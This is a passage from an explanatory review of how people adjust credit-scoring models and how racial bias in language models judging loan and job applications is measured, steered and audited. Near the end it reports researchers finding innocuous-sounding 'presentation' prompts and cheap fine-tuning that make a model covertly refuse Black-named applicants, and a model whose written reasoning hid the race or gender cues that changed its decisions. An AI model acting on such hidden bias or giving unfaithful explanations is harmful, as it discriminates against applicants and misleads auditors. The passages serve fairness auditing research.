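Moving a threshold trades missed illness against false alarms. A method that improves diagnosis should reduce one without increasing the other. Researchers can test this by setting the steered and unsteered models to the same specificity and comparing their sensitivity on new cases. Suppose steering raises sensitivity from 70% to 85% while specificity falls from 90% to 75%. If the unsteered model also reaches 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity with a lower threshold, steering did no more than changing the threshold would. If the unsteered model reaches only 78% sensitivity at that specificity, steering has improved sensitivity by seven points.

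Tests of a steered model also have to rule out simpler explanations for its success. Farina and colleagues recommend comparing it with models steered by random vectors, by the same vector reversed, and by a vector that merely favours "Yes". It should also be compared with the unsteered model given a better prompt, which might have been enough for NV-Reason. For written reports, evaluators have to count every type of error and weigh how serious each one is, because a single score can hide a drop in one type and a rise in another.

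Finally, the test patients should resemble those the model will be used on. Pneumonia was present in 62.5% of the X-rays that Farina and colleagues used. At its best, the steered NV-Reason detected 96.7% of these cases and correctly cleared 58.5% of the healthy children. If 5% of 1,000 children at a hospital had pneumonia, a model with the same rates would detect about 48 of the 50 sick children and wrongly flag about 394 of the 950 healthy ones. Its F1 score would drop from 0.87 to about 0.20, even though the model had not changed.

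## Lenders who can adjust a credit score

A borrower either repays a loan or doesn't, so lenders can measure the effect of human adjustment more directly than hospitals can. But algorithm aversion often stops staff from using the model at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its answers, even by a couple of points.

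### Permission to change a forecast

In the first of their four studies, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. The participants had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model made estimates from the same nine facts. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

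Some participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Others could choose the model and adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or choose it and replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number. The later studies offered similar choices, and one used a new task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers.

| Study | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could |
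|---|---|---|
| 1: test results, 288 people | 32% | 76% with changes of up to 10 percentiles; 73% with any change to 10 forecasts |
| 2: airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% with changes of up to 5 ranks; 77% with any change to 10 forecasts |
| 3: test results, 816 people | 47% | 71% with changes of up to 10 percentiles; 71% with up to 5; 68% with up to 2 |

The third study has the most surprising result. Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 barely matters when the model is usually off by 17.5. Participants with the limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

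The effect on choice replicated with new participants and a new task, but the same team ran all the studies. The participants were young adults in a laboratory or online workers earning a dollar or two. Dietvorst and colleagues say research on professional forecasters would be especially informative.

### Using a model and improving on it

The choice rates show that people accept a model more readily when they can adjust it, but the fourth study, with 818 people, gives little evidence that their adjustments improve the forecasts. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned each person a method. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could change them freely, and people who could change them by at most 10 percentiles came in between.

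Yet the people who could make changes were more satisfied with their method, and seeing their results discouraged them less from using it. A bank that chose the system its staff liked best might well end up with the less accurate one.

In the second round, participants picked their own method. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own judgement and 20.25 for people who changed the model's forecasts freely. It was 18.2 for people who left the model's forecasts alone and 17.9 for people who could change each one by up to 10 percentiles. The difference between these last two groups could easily be due to chance.

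A rough calculation shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose these errors apply to the choice rates in the third study, where 47% used a model they couldn't change and 71% used one they could change by up to 10 percentiles. The average errors would be

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no changes:}\quad & 0.47\times 18.2+0.53\times 24.5\approx 21.5\\
\text{limited changes:}\quad & 0.71\times 17.9+0.29\times 24.5\approx 19.8\\
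\text{free changes:}\quad & 0.71\times 20.25+0.29\times 24.5\approx 21.5
\end{aligned}$$

The third line assumes that free changes would also attract 71% of people. Limited changes help almost entirely because fewer people rely on their own judgement, and free changes make forecasts worse by enough to cancel that benefit. The numbers are only indicative, since the people who reject the model may also be careless forecasters. But the second study found something similar: people who could replace 10 forecasts chose the model much more often than people who could change nothing, and performed about the same.

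Limiting staff to small changes makes sense when they have no information beyond what the model uses, as when everyone guessed test results from the same nine facts. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors and their small ones did not. People tend to make a large change when they have learned something important, and a tight limit would block it. Loan officers and suppliers often have information about a borrower that the model lacks, so they provide a better test of the second claim.

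### A slider on the credit line

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that lend to other businesses by supplying goods and letting them pay later. These lenders had nearly 500,000 borrowers in total. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network estimates how likely a business is to pay on time and recommends a credit line, the most that a supplier should let it owe.

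On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" to reflect private information about the borrower. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders without the slider could sometimes depart from the recommendation too, but internal controls required many of them to include the Credit2B report in a loan's paperwork, and some needed a senior manager's approval to deviate. Moving the slider changed the figure on the report itself, so the paperwork matched the lender's judgement. The experiment therefore compared lenders who had more freedom to deviate with lenders who had less, and people made the lending decisions in both groups.

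To measure the effect, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Simply comparing the slider group before and after November would confuse the effect of the slider with whatever else changed that winter. They therefore subtracted the change among lenders without the slider:

$$\text{effect}=(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $S$ is the average for lenders with the slider and $C$ is the average for the control group. Suppose, with invented figures for the changes, that the gap between the amount lent and the recommended line grows from 51% to 72% of the line in the slider group, and from 51% to 54% in the control group. The slider's effect is $21-3=18$ percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the slider, which is reasonable here because chance decided who got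 it and the groups had behaved almost identically in the previous two months.

The real effect was also about 18 percentage points. The gap started at about 51% of the recommended line, so the increase was closer to a third of the gap's starting level, although Costello and colleagues call it an 18% larger increase. When they compared lenders dealing with the same borrower in the same month, the effect was 13 points. They inferred these effects from the amounts lent, because Credit2B didn't record where lenders left the slider.

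Lenders with the slider didn't lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved some of their credit from the safest borrowers to borrowers with lower scores. Even so, they saw a 13% larger reduction in loans that went from current to overdue. Their borrowers' average score at Experian, a separate credit bureau, also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

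These gains came only from private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Lenders with the slider did no better than the control group on listed companies or on private companies that used social media. A supplier may learn from a phone call that a small workshop has a big order coming, and the model won't have that information if the workshop never posts anything online. The lenders' notes contain this kind of information, such as one borrower's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start. The advantage may not last, since a model that collects more data will include more of what only the supplier knows now.

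Where many lenders competed for the same borrower, the slider made credit risk worse. Payments deteriorated relative to the control group, and Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. Total orders grew 68% more among lenders with the slider, so lenders may have accepted the risk to win business. But Costello and colleagues could measure orders only for each lender as a whole, so they can't show that the extra orders came from borrowers with many competing lenders.

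The follow-up ended only two months after the launch month, which is long enough to see late payments but not bankruptcies. The researchers hadn't registered their subgroups in advance, though a separate automated search found the largest departures from the model among much the same kinds of borrower. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, although it doesn't invalidate a randomized comparison.

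### Loan officers with the final say

At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020. An AI system made them alone from 2021 until mid-2023, when the company brought officers back to make the decisions with access to the AI's recommendations. A new cap on interest rates had limited the AI's ability to charge risky borrowers more, and competition was pushing the company towards customers with less informative records.

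In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that a lending company approved in 2024. The AI analysed more than 20,000 variables and recommended whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigned each application at random to one of its officers, who spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding.

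The officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 for the AI's recommendations. Their contribution averaged 0.21% of the amount lent, but it varied greatly, and in about 43% of cases their changes reduced the profit.

The average gain is less certain than it looks because nobody can observe how a loan on the AI's terms would have turned out. Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have been just as likely to default on those terms. The AI recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the company would have lent that money to other people at the previous month's average rate. Officers also approved credit lines 27% larger on average, and the larger amounts account for most of the difference in profit, so some of the officers' apparent skill may be a willingness to lend more.

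The company could be generous partly because it was very good at collecting debts. Its methods could include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. The profit calculation does not include the harm this does to the borrower.

The table shows how the officer's contribution to profit differed when a loan had each characteristic, which helps identify when an officer is useful. Some figures are converted from effects that Chen and colleagues give in standard deviations.

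| Characteristic of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
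| Officer asks for information the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval falls in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Officers added value when they learned something that was hard to find in a database. For example, one noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Other influences made officers' adjustments worse, and these effects were often larger. For example, the company displayed each officer's progress on a big screen so that colleagues could compare themselves, and the adjustments made by officers who had fallen behind were less profitable.

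Chen and colleagues treat the figure for borrowers with other loans as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI is better at complicated cases and officers should have deferred to it. This slightly overstates the evidence, since an officer who trusted the AI but misjudged how several debts affect each other would produce the same pattern. Asking for documents that the AI has already read is a more direct sign of distrust, although an officer might also do this to check for fraud.

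The model may eventually gain access to the useful information. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort the officers' notes by topic. A lender could do the same and feed the results into its credit model. The lender would still need the officer to ask about the daughters, but perhaps not to decide how much their support is worth.

In July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to how many loans its officers approved and how many of those loans defaulted when it evaluated them. Information about family support and business prospects then contributed more to profit, and hometown ties did less harm. But falling behind colleagues did more harm, as did the two supposed signs of algorithm aversion. An officer who is newly responsible for defaults has reason both to investigate more carefully and to trust only their own judgement. The company was reorganising its departments at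 about the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

### Showing officers the model's reasons

If officers' changes help in some cases and do harm in others, a lender needs a way to encourage the helpful ones. Telling officers to be more sceptical would probably produce more helpful and more harmful changes. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested a more specific approach in *The Power of Disagreement*, using a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

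In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which the reasons seemed to contradict each other or didn't fit the applicant. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators usually did best to follow it, and those who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

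In a hypothetical case, an algorithm refuses a shopkeeper a loan and lists "five loans repaid early" among the factors against her. The refusal alone would give a loan officer no particular reason to question it, but seeing that factor gives the officer a good reason to look again, even without knowing anything else about the shopkeeper.

The reasons in the loan experiment sometimes looked odd when the algorithm was wrong, whereas a citation looks just as convincing beside a wrong diagnosis. A lender could easily lose that warning sign if its software turned the same factors into a smooth paragraph.

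The corrections mostly helped applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans, so they improved the decisions rather than just lowering the threshold for approval. These applicants would otherwise have had little chance to correct the mistake themselves.

Officers may need enough information to check the machine's reasons. For example, it is hard to dispute that a borrower's income is unstable without seeing the income. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias and led evaluators to rethink their judgements.

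### Why customers follow a banker

Bank customers also have to decide whether to trust a model. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of a large German savings bank who were considering investments in personal loans. First, 27 bankers recommended which loans to invest in, once before and again after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had no private information to add.

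The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time. They were three percentage points less accurate on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear whether giving bankers the final say made the advice better or worse.

The researchers then gave the advice to 130 customers, some of whom would receive the actual proceeds of one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone.

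Customers in a third group received the joint advice but thought the banker had produced it without AI. They followed it about as readily as customers who knew about the AI, so customers were apparently responding to the banker's involvement and not to the idea that two advisers are better than one. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason. The effect in the bank was strongest for riskier investments.

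Following the advice more closely left customers better off because most of it was good. But three of the ten recommendations from each source were wrong, and a banker's involvement doesn't help customers identify which three. Involving a person can make customers more comfortable with an automated recommendation without making it more accurate, so a bank with a poor model would benefit from the same effect at its customers' expense.

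People who follow an AI's advice don't necessarily invest better. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment with pension portfolios, participants responded substantially to the AI's advice, but mainly by changing how much risk they took. Their risk-adjusted returns did not robustly improve.

### Car loans without an underwriter

The strongest evidence against human judgement comes from a randomized experiment in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters, who decide whether to make a loan and on what terms, with an algorithm that made both decisions itself. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The difference in default rates is relative, so if 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

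The working paper by Jansen and colleagues reports a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications. Random assignment matters because a lender that chose which applications to give to people would probably give them the difficult ones, and people would then look worse even if they were just as good.

Underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm remained fairly steady. The gap was also larger near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues give the example of an underwriter who offers too low a price to win the loan from a competitor.

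Some of the algorithm's extra profit came from charging higher interest rates. But higher rates alone can't explain why fewer of its borrowers defaulted, since a more expensive loan is normally harder to repay. The algorithm also seems to have been better at assessing risk.

These results don't necessarily contradict those from the slider experiment and the Chinese lender, where people improved on a model, because the studies compare different things.

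| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | People deciding, against an algorithm deciding alone | The algorithm earned more and had fewer defaults |
| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with a model and a slider, against lenders with the same model and less freedom | More freedom helped with very opaque firms and hurt where lenders competed |
| Chen and colleagues | An officer's final decision, against the estimated result of the AI's recommendation | A small average gain, with losses in 43% of cases |
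| Wang and colleagues | Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons, against evaluators who didn't | Disagreements became more selective and more useful |
| Yang and colleagues | Customers advised by a banker with an AI, against customers advised by an AI | Similar accuracy, but customers followed the banker more |

An algorithm can outperform a person working alone, and that person's adjustments can still improve its results. Suppose officers earn $100 per loan on their own and an algorithm earns $110. If officers start with the algorithm's recommendation and change it only when they have relevant information that it lacks, they might earn $112. If they change it whenever they feel like it, they might earn $105. In both cases, the algorithm could still assess the average loan better than the officers do alone.

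The studies also found similar patterns in people's mistakes. Car-loan underwriters did badly on complex applications, and the Chinese officers did badly when borrowers had several debts. In car lending, China and the slider experiment, decisions got worse when the person deciding had a reason to want the deal. None of these studies shows that a lender should give staff unlimited discretion. The car-loan experiment doesn't justify removing all discretion either, because it didn't test how well underwriters adjust an algorithm's decisions.

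### One good override and one bad one

An invented example shows how the same freedom can make money and lose it. A supplier is considering a $10,000 order on credit from each of two customers, a bakery and a furniture shop. If a customer pays, the supplier earns $1,000. If not, it loses the $9,000 that the goods cost. By the threshold rule, it should refuse credit when the chance of non-payment is above

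$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+9{,}000}=10\%.$$

The model puts the chance at 12% for both customers and recommends refusing them. A credit officer approves both.

The officer approves the bakery because its owner has just shown her a signed contract to supply a hospital. The contract isn't in any database the model uses, and with it the true chance of non-payment is 4%. The expected profit is

$$0.96\times 1{,}000-0.04\times 9{,}000=\$600.$$

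She approves the furniture shop because a rival supplier has offered it credit and she is behind on her sales target. She knows nothing new about whether the shop will pay, so the chance is still 12%:

$$0.88\times 1{,}000-0.12\times 9{,}000=-\$200.$$

One override of each kind leaves the supplier $400 better off on average. But if sales pressure leads to more than three bad overrides for every good one, the supplier would earn more by taking away the officer's discretion. A tougher sales target would be enough to shift the balance, even if the model and the officer's skill stayed the same.

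The supplier would need a record of many overrides, sorted by the reason for each, to learn which of the two kinds makes money. The outcomes of these two alone wouldn't be enough, because the furniture shop has an 88% chance of paying, which would make the officer look shrewd, and the bakery has a 4% chance of failing, which would make her look reckless.

Limiting the size of changes wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would reduce the gains from good overrides as well as the losses from bad ones. If the officer could approve only half of each order, the expected gain from the bakery would fall to $300 and the expected loss on the furniture shop to $100.

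Requiring a written reason would do more to separate them. A colleague can check whether the hospital contract exists. The officer could also write that she wants to keep the furniture shop from going to a rival. If the shop's future orders are worth more than $200 in profit, approving this one is a sensible investment, even though it would count as a mistake in a study of late payments. But the supplier should openly treat this as a decision about how much to spend on winning customers, not as a judgement about whether the shop will pay.

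## Changing how a language model judges loan applicants

A lender that used a language model to judge loan applications could change all its decisions at once by rewriting the model's instructions or altering its internal state. Researchers who test such changes on mortgage applications acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a general-purpose language model approve mortgages. They use mortgages because the answer is a yes or no and an interest rate, so unequal treatment is easy to measure.

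### The same applicant twice

The basic test is to give a model the same application twice, changing only a cue to the applicant's race, sex or age. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers answered job advertisements with comparable CVs under different names. A language model is easier to test than an employer because it can judge each copy with no memory of the other. It should also give the same answer to the same text every time if its random variation is switched off, so any difference must come from the cue.

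Let $G(x,c)$ be 1 if the model approves financial profile $x$ with cue $c$, and 0 if it refuses. Over $N$ profiles, the approval gap is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[G(x_i,\text{white})-G(x_i,\text{Black})\bigr].$$

A model can show no average racial gap in approvals even when race affects individual decisions. Suppose that out of 100 profiles, a model approves only the white version of ten and only the Black version of another ten. The approval rates are equal, but race decided the outcome for 20 profiles. A careful test therefore also counts the decisions that change with the applicant's race.

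Stating the applicant's race is the cleanest cue, but real lenders wouldn't include it. Names, cities and universities are more realistic cues, but they also carry other information. For example, one study below compares Howard University, a historically Black institution, with Brigham Young University, where almost every student belongs to the Mormon church, so switching universities changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race.

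### Asking for no bias

Instructing the model looked very promising at first. Bowen, Price and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024) that telling a model to use no bias removed the racial gap in its approvals. They gave more detail in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025).

The researchers made six copies of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Being Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as losing 120 points of credit score. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* estimates that, among real lenders,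 recorded risk factors leave only 1 to 2 percentage points of the racial gap in refusals unexplained.

The researchers then put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared because the model approved more Black applicants, while approvals of white applicants barely changed. The rate gap fell to 14 basis points. Suggested rates fell for both groups, by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants, although the researchers hadn't asked for lower rates. On an average loan of $334,000, 11 basis points saves the borrower roughly $360 a year.

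Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

This work is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers found that all eight models they tested suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but they tried the instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo with race stated outright. When they signalled race through applicants' names, the gaps were much smaller, at 1.3 percentage points for approvals and 10 basis points for interest rates. They didn't test whether the instructions would reduce those smaller gaps.

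A lender could also delete the line that states the applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues' 2026 conference slides report a test of this on 1,000 real loans with known credit scores. After adjustment for risk, the model suggested rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when their race was included. Deleting it reduced the difference to about 5 basis points, which could easily have been due to chance. Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on their payments, so the higher rates had no obvious business justification.

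Asking a smaller model to be fair can make it more biased. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested Google's Gemma 2B on invented job applicants. Telling the model not to discriminate raised their measure of racial bias from 8.55 to 20.34 and cut acceptances by 20 points. Telling it that race must not influence the decision reduced the measure to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone, so that prompt would look best to anyone who checked only the bias score.

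### Editing the model instead

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) warns that a prompt may hide bias without removing it. The warning is based on how strongly the models represent race internally, and the paper's main results include no direct comparison with the "no bias" instruction. The results do show that the racial gap in quoted rates is sensitive to the prompt's wording. Given only a credit score and a race, the small model Mistral v0.3 quoted Black applicants rates 31 basis points higher than white applicants when the prompt called it a white loan officer, and 37 basis points lower when the prompt called it a Black loan officer.

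Their alternative was activation steering. They found the direction from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They then tested it on 197 simulated mortgage applicants with realistic incomes, debts and credit scores, using five open models from 2024. These are the results with race stated in the application:

| Model | Average rate gap, before and after (basis points) | Applicants whose rate depended on race, before and after |
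|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 → 12.8 | 64 → 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 | 75 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 6.1 | 24 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 → 9.5 | 31 → 10 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 → 3.9 | 52 → 19 |

The average gap shrank in every model, but race still changed some applicants' rates in all of them. The figures also somewhat overstate the edit's success, because Cook and Kazinnik chose its strength using the same applicants they tested it on.

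The bigger problem is that the researchers closed the gap by applying the edit to only one racial group's applications. A lender that did this would have to sort applicants by race and process them differently, which fair-lending law is supposed to prevent. In four of the five models, the best setting altered the white applicants' files. Black applicants had been getting higher rates on average, so this presumably closed the gap mostly by charging white applicants more.

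That makes the two groups' rates more equal. The main results measure only the difference between those rates, so we can't tell from them whether either group's rates matched the risk of lending to that group.

### Equal decisions, different internals

A model can also treat Black and white applicants equally while its internal state differs between them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

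The average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The states themselves are also very large, and at the two layers the researchers checked, the difference was about 1% of the state's size.

They then used that average difference as a steering direction. They took 100 pairs and tried every second layer from 0 to 46, at strengths from 5 to 40 times the average difference. The test had four conditions:

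| Applicant's name and original decision | Direction of steering | Result in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| White, approved (32 applications) | Towards Black names | Nearly all became refusals at layers 18 to 24 and strength 40 |
| Black, approved (31) | Towards white names | Little effect |
| White, refused (68) | Towards Black names | Little effect |
| Black, refused (69) | Towards white names | Little effect |

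The second row is the least certain, because the paper's text describes those applications as refusals.

Tripathy and Buckmann see a hidden, one-way bias in this asymmetry. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the direction just pushes the model towards refusal. In that case, it should flip decisions in the first group and leave the second and third unchanged. The useful comparison is therefore between the first and fourth groups, because reversing the direction should turn some refusals into approvals, and it hardly did.

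But the refused applications may just have been further from the threshold. Suppose approved applications clear it by 1 unit and refused ones miss it by 5. A push of 3 units would flip every approval and no refusals, even if it worked equally well in both directions. The model refused nearly three-quarters of all applications, including those with terrible credit scores, so many refusals were probably not close to the threshold. A fairer test would compare approvals and refusals at the same distance from it.

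The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best in later layers and on applicants with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably flip decisions because the model stopped giving coherent answers.

### Does the hidden difference do anything?

The obvious objection is that a strength of 40 is far larger than the effect of a name in an ordinary decision. Changing a name moves the internal state by about one average difference, and in the paired test this changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs. Forty times that difference is about 40% of the size of the whole state. A push that large could produce refusals through a pathway that names don't normally affect.

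The researchers found that a direction taken from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10 when they added it at layer 24. But the difference vector is much longer at layer 46, so adding ten times that vector may well change the model's activations more than adding forty times the other.

The researchers also tried a placebo, steering with the average difference between two sets of names from the same racial group. It flipped far fewer decisions. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, and the researchers don't report scaling them up to match. Weaker steering would probably flip fewer decisions whatever the vectors represented.

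A first control would use placebo and random vectors of the same length. If those also turned approvals into refusals, the model would be refusing applicants merely because its computation was disturbed.

Matching the lengths still wouldn't show what happens in ordinary decisions. For that, researchers need to change the racial part of the internal state by a natural amount. Nguyen and Tan's method does this by swapping that part between two real applicants. If $h_t$ is one applicant's internal state, $h_s$ is another's, and $P$ picks out the part associated with race, the new state is

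$$h_t'=(I-P)\,h_t+P\,h_s.$$

The first term keeps everything about the original applicant except the racial part, and the second adds the racial part from the other applicant. $I$ leaves a state unchanged. Gemma 3 would be a good model to try this on. The test would use many applicants close to the threshold and measure changes in the model's confidence as well as its decisions.

If the swap changed no decisions, the model is probably not using the racial information. If it did change decisions, the equal approval rates might depend on two influences that normally cancel out, such as a racial penalty in one part of the model and a correction in another. That would be much more worrying, because a new prompt or an update could stop the two influences from cancelling out.

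### A comparison from hiring

In hiring, an edit of natural size did make a difference. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first showed that anti-bias instructions worked in a simple test where models screened CVs. But when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the bias returned despite the same instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview offers rose from 2% to 11%.

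GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt included a description of Meta and the models gave yes-or-no answers. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. An employer would find these effects hard to predict.

The bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of the racial bias in the mortgage studies. An edit that always pushed in Black applicants' favour would have made it worse. Karvonen and Marks instead moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups:

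$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)u.$$

Here $v$ is the model's internal state, $u$ is a direction of length 1 associated with race, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the state's position along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If states for white names average 3 and states for Black names average 1, the edit sets every state's position to 2. The researchers did the same for gender. Unlike Cook and Kazinnik's edit, this one treats every application alike, so it doesn't require knowing the candidate's race.

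It reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, but they also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a university's alumni network. Removing a normal-sized difference eliminated most of the bias, so the racial information was very likely affecting these models' ordinary decisions.

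After editing, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points in Mistral Small, 0.48 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Neither figure measures whether the edited models chose better candidates, which an employer would most want to know.

A single edit also may not work everywhere. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57% by averaging out the part of its internal state that represents race, but changing the prompt's format could make the method fail.

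### What an auditor can miss

An auditor who sees only a model's decisions can establish how it treats the tested applications under the tested instructions. The results for Gemma 3 were reassuring, but the lender might change the instructions a week later, and the audit would not cover the new ones.

Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that didn't mention race but would make Gemma 3 refuse more applicants with Black names. The most effective one told Gemma 3 to favour people whose overall presentation, including name and region, resembled the most successful past borrowers. On 500 new pairs, Gemma 3 approved 37.6% of the applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. In one of the search's four runs, the largest gap was under two percentage points. Still, a manager could write a similar instruction about "community fit" without intending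 to discriminate.

The researchers also retrained 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters to make it refuse applicants with Black names. The training took 500 pairs of applications and less than a dollar of computing. This is less revealing than it sounds, since they were directly teaching the model to discriminate. The same method could probably teach it an arbitrary rule, such as refusing people whose names begin with J.

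An auditor should therefore test the exact model and instructions that the lender uses, with realistic applications, and repeat the test whenever either changes. An auditor with access to the model's internals could also run the swapping experiment. Any model that can read names will have internal states that differ between them, so these differences are not a reason on their own to fail it. The auditor should check whether they affect decisions or could easily start to.

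The problem may not be directly visible in a model's internal features. When Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 3, they found no feature that clearly stood for race.

### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

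The government changed Regulation B in 2026, but apparently not this part. The National Consumer Law Center lists three major changes, which took effect on 21 July. The new rule says that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. It also weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator will no longer use disparate-impact analysis under the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says that courts may not agree with the regulator's reading of the law.

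This probably makes paired tests more valuable. If a model refuses a Black applicant and approves the same application from a white one, that is evidence of different treatment because of race, which the Act still forbids. A gap from a neutral-looking fact, such as the applicant's city, would be harder to challenge under the new rule.

A lender should check a language model's reasons for a decision before copying them into a letter to the applicant, because they can sound sensible and still omit a factor that changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

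The lender could find better reasons by changing one financial fact at a time. Suppose a model refuses an applicant whose debt payments take up 45% of her income. If it approves her at 38%, and no reasonable change to her credit score or loan amount has the same effect, her debt is a reason she can check and act on. Before sending the letter, the lender should also check whether the model approves her when only her name changes, which would be a serious problem.

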